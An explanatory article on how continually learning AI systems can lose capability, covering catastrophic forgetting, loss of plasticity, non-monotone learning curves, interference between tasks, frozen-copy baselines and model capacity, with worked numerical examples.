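# Can a learning AI system become less capable over time? Mechanisms and evidence

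## What it means for a learning system to lose capability

An AI system that keeps learning can become less capable over time in several ways. More training can lower its performance on the task it is being trained for. Training on one task can also damage its performance on others, because the system uses the same parameters for all of them. A network with a long history of training can become worse at learning anything new, even while it keeps its existing skills. Sometimes only the measured performance declines, because the test or the world changed while the system stayed the same. None of these outcomes is inevitable, since training ordinarily makes systems better. Whether a system has declined, and whether learning caused the decline, depends on what one compares it with.

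### How a model learns

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, treats a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights at one moment. Developers save such snapshots, called checkpoints, during training.

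Adjusting the weights requires a measure of error, the loss. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that really came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 a loss of about 1.39. The training program then works out the gradient, which states how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

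new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A model with a single weight can show how training improves one answer and worsens another. The model multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 2. For an input of 3 it answers 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. The gradient is −18, so one step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the weight to 2.18 and the answer to 6.54, which reduces the error to about 6.05. If the model should also answer 2 for an input of 1, it was exactly right before the step but now answers 2.18. This effect is called interference, where an update lowers the error on one thing and raises it on another because both use the same weights. Large networks have far more room to fit several tasks at once, but a plain gradient step is computed only from the current examples and includes nothing to preserve what the model could already do.

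Developers of language models apply these steps in phases. Pre-training comes first and trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Continued pre-training does the same with newer or more specialised text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, some procedure gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from people's preferences. A reward that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy reward.

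A system can also adapt without changing its weights. A model's answer depends partly on its context, which is the text in front of it when it answers. Many products store notes or past conversations in a memory and copy passages from it into the context. Adaptation covers all of these changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight methods on one language model, treats them all as updates. Between one stage and the next, an update may change the weights, edit the instructions, write to a memory or do nothing.

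How easily a change can be undone depends on where it is stored. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an operator can delete a bad document from a memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Still, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, concludes from several recent benchmarks that over a long enough period of use, a memory that only accumulates can leave a system worse off than having no memory.

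### Which stretch of time

Most language models in use do not change their weights in response to users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may collect feedback from conversations, but it trains a new version separately, tests it and then releases it. So if a model with fixed weights seems worse on Friday than on Monday, the cause must be its context or memory, the software around it, the questions, chance, or a replacement with a new version, rather than changes to its weights from that week's conversations. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because companies disclose little about when they update their models.

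"Over time" can refer to three periods. Within one training run, a later checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one. Across releases, version 2 may be worse at something than version 1, but if version 2 was trained separately, this is not a case of a learner getting worse. During use, a system may decline as it adapts to what it encounters. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly describes continual learning as spanning pre-training, the training that follows it, and use. It stresses that each new round of training can erode what earlier rounds established, so a developer who checks only the latest round may miss the damage.

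Some commercial systems keep changing their weights after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for more learning after deployment, gives the example of Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders updates itself from the results of its matches. It also notes that learning is pointless for a checkers program that already plays the solved game perfectly. Further changes to such a program could at best do no harm. Most systems are far from perfect, so there is strong pressure to let them learn.

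### Four patterns of decline

In the simplest pattern of decline, a system gets worse at its target task, the task people judge it on, as it continues to adapt. This can happen when the system learns from bad examples, or when training keeps increasing a proxy reward that no longer tracks what people wanted.

A model can get worse at other tasks while it improves at the target task. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical questions may answer them better but write worse code. When the loss is sharp, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Whether the loss counts as a decline on the target task depends on who is judging, because for a programmer who uses the fine-tuned model to write code, coding is the target task.

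A network can also lose some of its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. It may keep its current scores but need more examples than before to learn a new task, or never reach the level that a fresh network would. Tests of current skills do not detect this loss because it appears only when the network is trained on something new.

An apparent decline is one in which a score or an impression gets worse but capability does not. Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance is what it scores on a particular test. A stricter grader, a shorter time limit or a clumsy instruction lowers performance but not capability. Scores also vary by chance. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly on average will often score 76 or 84 on a test of 100 questions. Users' complaints that a chatbot has become worse may reflect a real loss of capability or any of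 these other causes.

Some losses are hard to classify as real or apparent. Hou and colleagues describe "spurious forgetting", in which a model fails at an old task after new training although the underlying knowledge remains and the ability can be recovered. Performance has really fallen for a user who needs the answer today, but the problem is easier for a developer to fix than erased knowledge.

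### The frozen copy as baseline

Learning has made a system worse if the system would have performed better without learning. The best way to estimate how it would have performed is to run a frozen copy, which is the same system with learning switched off, on the same tasks at the same time, with the same tools and settings. The system's own past score is easier to obtain, but it becomes misleading as soon as the tasks change.

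Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change around a deployed system. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions change with seasons, markets and wear. The people in charge come to want something different. Finally, situations arise that the system's finite training did not cover.

A language model can score worse over time without changing, because the correct answers change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that models do best on text from years close to their training data. Their loss grows with distance in time, and it grows faster for later text than for earlier text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on how language models answer questions about statutes, describes a similar result from medicine, where eight models did much worse on questions that needed an up-to-date verdict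 and often gave the outdated one. A fixed model in this position has not lost capability, since it would still get the same score on the old test.

To see how to separate the two effects, suppose an assistant scored 80 at release and has been learning for a year, and its developer has kept a frozen copy.

| | Test from release day | Test of today's work |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 80 | 65 |
| Learning system | 74 | 72 |

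The live score fell from 80 to 72, but the score of a system that does not learn fell by 15 points, so learning recovered 7 of them. Someone who saw only the live score might blame learning for the fall. The 6 points lost on the old test are more worrying, but some of them may not reflect lost capability, because some of the old answers may have become wrong and a well-informed system should no longer give them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* handles this difficulty by testing models on a separate set of Wikipedia facts that did not change during the period, so outdated answers cannot explain a falling score on that set.

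*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that carry something over from one task to the next, builds the comparison into its main measure. For each task it takes the reward of the system with its accumulated state and subtracts the reward of the same system run without it:

gain = reward with accumulated state − reward without it

The gain is the system's score with accumulated state minus its average score without it, so the task's difficulty for the system cancels out. A negative gain means that adaptation hurt performance, even if the raw score is high. To compare gains across tasks, the benchmark divides each gain by the headroom, which is the maximum score minus the average score without accumulated state. One extra point therefore counts for more when the baseline is 95 out of 100 than when it is 50.

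Comparing a system with a frozen copy of itself shows whether adaptation helped, but further controls are needed to find out which part of the adaptation helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends also comparing a memory system with one that has the full history in its context and with one that looks things up in a fixed collection. Otherwise, gains or losses caused by the extra text may be attributed to the memory.

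A claim that a system has declined also has to specify when the copy used for comparison was frozen. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a year-long simulation in which a small model learned each night from attempts it had judged successful. Its average score rose from 15 to about 52, then fell to 5 by the end of the year. When the score had fallen to 30, the model was still better than a copy frozen on the first day but much worse than one frozen at the peak, so it had gained from learning by the first comparison and declined by the second.

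### Measuring forgetting

Researchers who teach a model several tasks in sequence record the results in a grid. Let R(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after training stage i, with T stages in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this grid to define backward transfer, the average change in each earlier task between the moment the model had just learned it and the end:

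backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (R(T,j) − R(j,j)), for j from 1 to T − 1

A positive value means that later learning improved the earlier tasks, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a measure that starts from the best score the model ever had on the task before the final stage:

average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (best earlier R(i,j) − R(T,j)), for j from 1 to T − 1

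For example, a model might learn three tasks in sequence and score 90, 88 and 85 on them, each measured just after the model learns that task. After learning the third task, it scores 60 on task 1 and 75 on task 2. If neither task had a higher score in between, forgetting is 30 points on the first and 13 on the second. Average forgetting is then (30 + 13)/2 = 21.5 points, and backward transfer is −21.5.

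The two measures differ when accuracy on an old task rises before it falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. Their measure gives a forgetting of 0.3, while backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2 because it leaves out the temporary gain. Both measures are averages, so a rise of 20 points on one task and a fall of 20 on another can average to zero. Anyone who depends on the second task would want the full grid, which shows the fall.

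Neither formula includes the frozen copy's scores. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adds them to the grid as row 0, which records the model's scores before any update. If the model in the example had initially scored 50 on task 1, its final score of 60 would be 30 points below its best but 10 points above its initial score. Row 0 is especially important for language models because they have many abilities from pre-training that never appear as a stage in the sequence. Damage to those abilities doesn't change backward transfer, so researchers can detect it only by testing the abilities before and after the updates.

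The grid also provides an initial clue about the model's ability to learn. In the example, scores on newly learned tasks fall from 90 to 88 to 85, which might mean that the model is learning less well or only that the tasks are getting harder. To separate these explanations, Chaudhry and colleagues train a reference model on the data from all the tasks so far. They use "intransigence" for the gap between its score on the newest task and the learner's. If the reference model scores 92 on task 3, where the learner scored 85, the gap is 7 points. If the reference model also scores 85, there is no gap, and the task is simply harder. Intransigence is broader than loss of plasticity, because methods that deliberately hold weights in place to protect old tasks also produce it. A cleaner comparison is with a fresh network trained on the new task alone, using the same method and amount of data.

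### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical proofs can show that a decline must or cannot happen under stated assumptions, but not how often real systems meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time and can compare the learner with a frozen copy. This makes them the best guide to causes, although they mostly use models much smaller than commercial ones. Simulated deployments let a system learn from its own work for weeks or months while the experimenter records the true outcomes, but their weakness is that the user is simulated. Observational studies of real services cover the systems people depend on, but the investigator seldom knows what the company changed, or when.

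## What learning theory says about getting worse with more learning

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a learner performs on new cases after training on a limited number of examples. It describes two ways more learning can do harm. Training on more data can produce a worse model than training on less, and a further update can damage a model that already works.

### More data from the same source

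Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on examples drawn at random from a fixed source. The model's risk is its average loss on new examples from the same source. A learning curve plots this risk against n, the number of training examples. Any single training set can be unrepresentative, so theorists usually study the expected learning curve, which averages the risk over all the training sets of size n that the source could produce.

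One would expect this curve never to rise. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, turned the expectation into a definition. A learner is risk monotone at n if one more example does not make it worse on average:

expected risk with n + 1 examples ≤ expected risk with n examples

Stronger versions require this for every possible source of data, or for every n from some point onward. The expected curve itself can rise in at least three ways, although most of the researchers and practitioners who discussed the matter with Loog and his co-authors took monotonicity for granted and attributed any exceptions to small samples or the experimental set-up.

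### Peaking and dipping

In peaking, the error falls, climbs to a maximum and falls again as the training set grows. The standard case is a linear model, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example gives one equation for the d weights. When the number of examples, n, is far below d, many settings of the weights fit the data, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights. When n is far above d, the noise in the examples largely averages out. When n is close to d, only about one setting fits all the examples, noise included, and it may need very large weights.

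*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) traces the instability to directions in which the data hardly vary. The method divides by an estimate of the variation in each direction, so a small error in a small estimate has a large effect. Researchers first observed the peak in 1989, and for neural networks they now often call it double descent. The peak can occur even when the right model is among those the learner can choose. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can remove the peak if the developer tunes its strength carefully.

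In dipping, the error eventually rises and never falls back to its lowest level, even with unlimited data, so the best training set has a finite size. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires that no model available to the learner fits the source of the data correctly, and that training minimises something other than the measure used to judge the result.

Even a simple classifier can get worse with more training data. Suppose it labels an input x as positive if w × x is above zero and as negative otherwise, and training picks the weight w with the smallest squared error against the labels +1 and −1. In 80% of cases, x is 1 and the label is +1. In the other 20%, x is 10 and the label is −1. Any positive w gets 80% of cases right, and any negative w gets 20% right. Large inputs count for more in the squared error, so w turns negative when the rare cases make up more than one in eleven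 of the training examples. On average, the classifier is right 68% of the time after one training example and about 26% after ten. With unlimited data, it is right 20% of the time.

Loog and Viering also count negative transfer as dipping. In negative transfer, adding data from another source makes a model worse on the target task, because training now minimises error on the combined data rather than on the target task alone. Training on a proxy reward involves a similar mismatch.

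### Learners that can worsen at any sample size

Peaking depends on the size of the model relative to the data, and dipping depends on a mismatch between the loss used in training and the one used in evaluation. Loog and colleagues ruled out both explanations by judging each learner by the same loss it minimises in training and by allowing training sets of any size. They still proved that, for any training set size, there is a source of data on which one more example raises the expected risk. The proof covers linear models without a constant term that minimise the squared error, the absolute error or the hinge loss, which is common in classification. A similar proof covers the standard estimate of the variance of a normal distribution.

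In one example, the correct answer is always 1, and the input is 0.1 except in one case in 100,000, where it is 1. The model multiplies the input by a single weight. A weight of 10 gives the correct answer in the common case but gives 10 in the rare one. If a rare case gets into a small training set, it pulls the weight far below 10, and the model then gets the common case wrong.

The expected squared error is about 0.00082 with one training example and 0.00101 with 100. The larger set is a hundred times more likely to include a rare case, which still raises the error by about a quarter as much as it does with one example. With 1,000 examples, the common cases outweigh a rare one, and the expected error falls to about 0.00088.

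The theorem allows a different source for each n, so it does not imply that a learner keeps getting worse on one source. For the absolute error, Loog and Viering report an example in which the learning curve goes up and down forever. The usual remedies are also unreliable. In one example in the 2019 paper, regularisation made a monotone learner non-monotone, and in another, adding a constant term to the model did not remove the problem.

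These results are consistent with the standard guarantees of learning theory, under which the error of many learners approaches the best achievable level as n grows. Those guarantees only put an upper bound on the risk, and the risk can rise and fall beneath the bound even as the bound steadily falls. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, state that learners which minimise training error are monotone for broad classes of models. However, their argument rests on a steadily falling upper bound, which does not show that the risk itself is monotone.

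### How often measured curves misbehave

The theorems rely on sources constructed for the purpose, so they do not show how common the problem is. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 classification datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). The researchers trained each learner 25 times at each of many sample sizes and used a strict statistical test so that chance variation would rarely count as a rise in error.

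About 14% of the learning curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning non-monotone or non-convex. A convex curve has steadily diminishing returns, so a curve can be non-convex without ever rising, for example through a sudden late improvement. In about 10% of the curves, more data made the error significantly worse.

Some learners were much more prone to ill-behaviour than others. For several of them, the ill-behaviour depended on whether the experimenters had first standardised the inputs (rescaled every column to the same average and spread).

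| Learner | Ill-behaved curves, raw inputs | Ill-behaved curves, standardised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many decision trees combined) | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 42.6% |

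The peaks for linear discriminant analysis came where theory predicts them, when there were about as many training examples as features. The peaks for multilayer perceptrons came from the way the software divides the training set into small batches. At certain training set sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disturbed the training. The figure of 27.9% therefore partly reflects how one software library works, rather than a general property of neural networks. Yan and colleagues also used default settings and did not test whether tuning would remove the ill-behaviour. Their datasets are far smaller than the text on which developers train language models.

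Each point on a learning curve represents a separate model trained from scratch. If error rises between 1,000 and 1,100 examples, a developer who retrains on the larger set should expect a worse model than the smaller set would have given, even though no individual system has deteriorated. This matters for a company that retrains before each release, but a system that keeps adapting needs a different analysis.

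### One system that keeps updating

The simplest model of a system that accumulates experience, described by Novikov (2026) in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats experience as a list of situations, each of which the system has either mastered or not. If the system never forgets, each new encounter with a situation can only raise the probability that it has mastered that situation. Its overall performance therefore cannot fall while the mix of situations stays the same.

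If Novikov's model includes a fixed chance w of mastering a situation and a fixed chance u of forgetting it, q settles at w/(w + u). With w = 0.8 and u = 0.2, q settles at 0.8, so a system that started at 0.95 because of earlier training would decline to 0.8 as it kept learning.

This model simply assumes forgetting and, as Novikov notes, leaves out interference. A neural network has no separate slot for each situation, so one update can affect everything else that depends on the same weights. A short derivation gives this effect.

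Call the target task A and the new training data B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights, and let η be the learning rate. A training step on B changes the weights from w to w − ηg_B. The target loss near the old weights depends on its slope, which is g_A, and on its curvature, which a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H_A, records. Expanding the target loss to second order gives:

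change in target loss ≈ −η g_A·g_B + ½ η² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B

The product g_A·g_B is found by multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If it is positive, a small step on B also improves performance on the target task, which is how learning one thing can help with another. If it is negative, even a tiny step on B makes performance on the target task worse.

The curvature term grows with the square of the learning rate, so a step in a helpful direction can do harm if it is too large. For example, if g_A·g_B is 1 and g_Bᵀ H_A g_B is 4, the step lowers the target loss at learning rates below 0.5 and raises it at larger ones.

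A system that has already minimised its target loss is the most exposed to getting worse. Its gradient g_A is zero, so the term that could have lowered the loss vanishes, and the curvature term cannot be negative at a minimum. To this order of approximation, an update on other data can therefore only raise the target loss or leave it unchanged.

A linear model with two weights shows the effect in full. Its answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input. The weights start at (1, 0). The target example has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1, which the model gives exactly. The new example has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 0, but the model answers 1. The error is 1 and the gradient g_B is (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.5 the step is:

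(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The model now answers the new example correctly, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But its answer to the target example has dropped from 1 to 0.5, and the target loss has risen from 0 to 0.125. The formula gives the same increase, since g_A is zero and g_Bᵀ H_A g_B is 1, so the change is ½ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125. The formula is exact for a linear model with a squared-error loss.

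The model could have fit both examples with the weights (1, −1). The program missed this solution because it computed the step from the new example alone. A smaller learning rate would not have helped in the end, because repeated small steps on the new example follow the same line to the same weights, (0.5, −0.5). A safeguard that blocked only steps with a negative g_A·g_B would have allowed this step, because the product is zero.

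Returning to the old example helps. If training alternates between the two examples at the same learning rate, the remaining error on the target shrinks by a quarter each round, and the weights approach (1, −1). Mixing old examples into new training is called replay.

The derivation shows that interference can happen even when a network has enough capacity, but not how large the effect is in practice. Researchers measure this by training real networks on one task after another. Limited capacity is a separate cause of lost ability when no single setting of the weights works for every task.

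### Learning from noise

The new data can also come from the target task. Then g_B equals g_A on average but varies randomly between batches. Early in training, g_A is large and the steps mostly help. Near the best weights, g_A is close to zero, so steps can gain little, but the random part of g_B still contributes to the curvature term. Continued training can therefore make a good model worse even if every example is valid and the task never changes.

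The simplest case is a system that estimates one fixed number from noisy measurements, each with variance σ². It corrects its estimate after every measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (measurement − old estimate)

If the step for the nth measurement is 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all the measurements so far, and its variance is σ²/n. After 1,000 measurements the variance is 0.001σ².

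Now suppose the system switches to a constant step of 0.1. Each update keeps 0.9 of the old estimate and adds 0.1 of a new measurement, so the variance changes as follows:

new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 0.01σ²

One update raises the variance from 0.001σ² to about 0.011σ², and further updates take it to 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.053σ². The estimate ends up less precise, with about 53 times its original variance, because it now depends mainly on the last few dozen measurements and gives almost no weight to the first thousand.

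Novikov gives the corresponding result for gradient descent on noisy data. With a constant step size, the loss levels off above its minimum, and the gap is proportional to the step size. If the step size instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, the gap goes to zero under standard conditions.

Shrinking steps work best when the world stays the same, but they leave the system almost unable to respond when it changes. Suppose the true number jumps by σ after the first 1,000 measurements. The plain average needs another 1,000 measurements to close half the gap, while a constant step of 0.1 needs only seven. The table gives the expected squared error, in units of σ², after 100 further measurements.

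| | True number unchanged | True number jumped by σ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after 1,000 measurements | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| Plain average, still updating | 0.0009 | 0.83 |
| Constant step of 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

A system that learns with a constant step size does worse than its frozen copy as long as nothing changes, and much better once something does. Its designer has to choose the step size before knowing how fast conditions will change. A larger step size tracks changes sooner but makes the system more sensitive to noise, so a system that can adapt loses some precision while conditions are stable.

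### When more data reliably helps

Some learners provably improve on average with more data. One example fits a normal distribution with a spread fixed in advance, using the sample average to estimate the mean. Loog and colleagues prove that, for any source with bounded values, this learner never gets worse on average as the sample grows. Its excess risk is proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

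The average is a case of maximum likelihood, a method that picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that expected error never rises with more data in several further cases, including normal distributions with an unknown spread. Versions of the AI model GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, which answer a question that Viering, Mey and Loog posed in 2019.

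The measure of error is the KL divergence, which here expresses how far the fitted probability distribution is from the true one. For a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown variance, their formula gives an expected divergence of about 0.36 with 4 samples, 0.073 with 10 and 0.005 with 100. They also proved that each additional sample helps less than the one before.

Loog and colleagues had shown that the same estimate of the variance can get worse with more data. The two results are compatible because Sellke and Yin assume that the data come from a normal distribution, whereas the counterexample uses data that do not. Steady improvement with more data therefore depends here on the data coming from the kind of distribution the model assumes, which is rarely safe to take for granted outside mathematics.

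A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and revises these probabilities as data arrive. If the prior is correct, the expected loss of a Bayes-optimal learner never rises with more data. This expected loss is averaged over all the worlds in the prior, so the learner can still get worse in a particular one.

Loog and Viering illustrate the exception with a coin. The learner starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin happens to be fair, this is already exactly right, with an expected loss of 0.693. After one flip, the learner gives a probability of two thirds to the side that came up, and its expected loss on the fair coin rises to 0.752. But averaged over all possible biases, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.637, so the update was reasonable given what the learner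 knew.

### Accepting only updates that pass a test

A developer who cannot rely on a learner to be monotone can test each new model before adopting it. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) describes wrappers, procedures that train a new model in each round but keep the old one unless the new one does better. In the main version, the wrapper trains the new model using part of each new batch of data and tests both models on the rest. The new model replaces the old one only if a statistical test finds it significantly better. The test examples then join the training data for later rounds.

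Suppose the statistical test has a probability of at most α of accepting a model that is no better than the current one. Over n rounds, the probability that performance never falls is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.05, this guarantees a probability of about 60% over ten rounds but only 0.6% over a hundred. To guarantee 95% over a hundred rounds, α would have to be about 0.0005.

The wrapper did much better than this minimum in experiments. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary retraining made the model worse in 27% of rounds, compared with less than 1% with the wrapper. The average error over the whole run was about the same, 42% without the wrapper and 41% with it.

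A strict test can reject a real improvement if the test set is too small for the difference to reach significance, and Viering and colleagues saw some of their learners get stuck on an old model for this reason. A system that never updates is monotone, so monotonicity is useful only if the system also learns what it can from the data.

*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) presents a wrapper that needs no separate test data and achieves both with high probability when the loss has an upper limit. Loog and Viering describe a later result by Bousquet and colleagues for classification, which converts a learner into one whose expected error rate never rises.

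All these guarantees assume that the data used for the comparison represent the target task. In the example with two weights, a wrapper that tested only on the new example would have accepted the harmful step, because the loss on that example fell from 0.5 to 0. Including the target example in the test would have revealed the damage. Cursor checks each new checkpoint of its coding model for regressions, but such checks can likewise detect losses only in the abilities they cover.

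The guarantee of Viering and colleagues also requires fresh test examples in every round. A developer who keeps reusing the same test set will eventually accept some updates that do well on those examples by chance.

Finally, the target must not change. Mhammedi assumes that any fixed model keeps the same expected loss over time, and argues that this is the weakest condition under which monotonicity makes sense. The jump in the noise example violates this condition. A wrapper that kept testing updates against measurements from before the jump would have rejected the ones that brought the estimate to its new correct value.

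## How goals and data compete for a model's limited capacity

In the earlier example with two weights, interference did damage even though one setting of the weights, (1, −1), fitted both examples. Sometimes no setting fits everything the model is trained on. Emphasizing another goal or adding data on other subjects then makes the model worse at the target task, even if training finds the best weights available.

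### Shifting weight between two goals

Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Its target loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Its loss on another goal is ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. The developer trains on a mixture that gives a share λ to the other goal:

combined loss = (1 − λ) × ½(w − 1)² + λ × ½(w + 1)²

The combined loss is lowest at w = 1 − 2λ, where the target loss is 2λ². With λ = 0.1, the best weight is 0.8 and the target loss is 0.02. If the developer raises λ to 0.5, the best weight drops to 0, where the target loss is 25 times as high, at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 0, so ten steps take it from 0.8 to about 0.28 and raise the target loss to about 0.26. The combined loss falls at every step, so the model is improving by the developer's new measure.

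A second weight, v, removes the conflict if the input includes a marker showing which goal applies. Suppose the model answers w + v when the marker is for the target and w − v when it is for the other goal. Then w = 0 and v = 1 give zero loss on both goals, whatever the value of λ. The goals compete only when the model lacks the capacity to treat them separately or the information to tell them apart.

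### How many bits a model can store

Capacity is the amount of information a model of a given size can store, usually measured in bits per parameter (the parameters are mainly the model's weights). One bit can specify one of two equally likely options, and specifying a person's month of birth takes about 3.6 bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a GPT-style language model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which matches the earlier 3.6-bit figure by coincidence. The researchers trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a whole sequence carried 704. Random sequences have no general patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated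 how many bits it would still take to record each sequence with the model's help, and counted the bits saved as stored information.

As the training set grew, the amount of information a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

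In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter. The biographies listed details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Reaching this level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may not find the best possible weights, so the figures are better read as what training achieved than as a strict ceiling.

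A model that has reached its capacity does not necessarily get worse with more data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those details with general patterns. Error on new text followed the double descent described in the previous section, peaking when the dataset's size was close to the model's capacity.

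### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how useless data affect a model's storage of useful facts. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies that the models were supposed to learn, and the other seven eighths came from junk, the biographies of 100 million other invented people. The table compares the useful knowledge these models stored with the amount that models stored after 100 exposures without junk.

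| Other seven eighths of the data | Exposures to each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored, compared with no junk and 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Junk | 600 | 2/3 |
| Junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Junk, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Junk, with a marker on useful text | 300 | the same |
| The same 1,000 people repeated | 100 | the same |

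The experiment mainly shows that varied junk slows the learning of useful facts. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk data, most of whom appeared only about once or not at all, so the junk took up little storage. Much of the lost knowledge also returned with more exposures, which would not happen if junk had filled the space. But the recovery was incomplete. With 1,000 exposures and no junk, the models would have stored about twice as much as the baseline in the table.

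The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography. Like the marker in the example with two weights, it lets training treat the two kinds of text differently. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address could serve as the marker for real documents. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed markers let a model match the results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with 60 billion, while coarse markers made no noticeable difference. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models trained only on marked text do worse when the marker is missing, so its method leaves the markers out for the last tenth of training.

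### Why facts can drop out all at once

Ordinary web text, unlike junk data, is full of useful patterns, but these also compete with rare facts for space in a model. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models, a family of open language models in many sizes, on a mix of web text and invented biographies. The mixing ratio r is the share of tokens from biographies. In one set of runs, models with 70 million parameters trained from scratch on 32 billion tokens that included the biographies of 320,000 people. Random guessing would give about 0.4% correct answers.

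| Mixing ratio r | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Longer training did not make up for a low ratio. At r = 0.2, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so that the model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero. At r = 0.4, about 400 exposures were enough for 40% recall. In the junk experiment, by contrast, more exposures recovered most of the loss.

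Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A fully trained model with limited capacity has the lowest loss when each unit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the loss most. Suppose the k-th unit used for web text reduces the loss by (1 − r)/k, because the most useful patterns come first. Suppose also that each unit used for facts reduces the loss by 0.3r, because all the facts are equally common.

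With 10 units in total, facts earn space only if they save more than the tenth unit of web text:

0.3r > (1 − r)/10, so r > 0.25

With 20 units, the last unit of web text saves only (1 − r)/20, so the threshold falls to about 0.14. At r = 0.4, the best allocation for the 10-unit model gives about half its space to facts. If r drops to 0.2, a unit of facts saves 0.06, while even the tenth unit of web text saves 0.08. The best allocation then no longer includes any facts, although they still make up a fifth of the data. In the 20-unit model, the same drop in r reduces the space for facts from about 15 units to 7.

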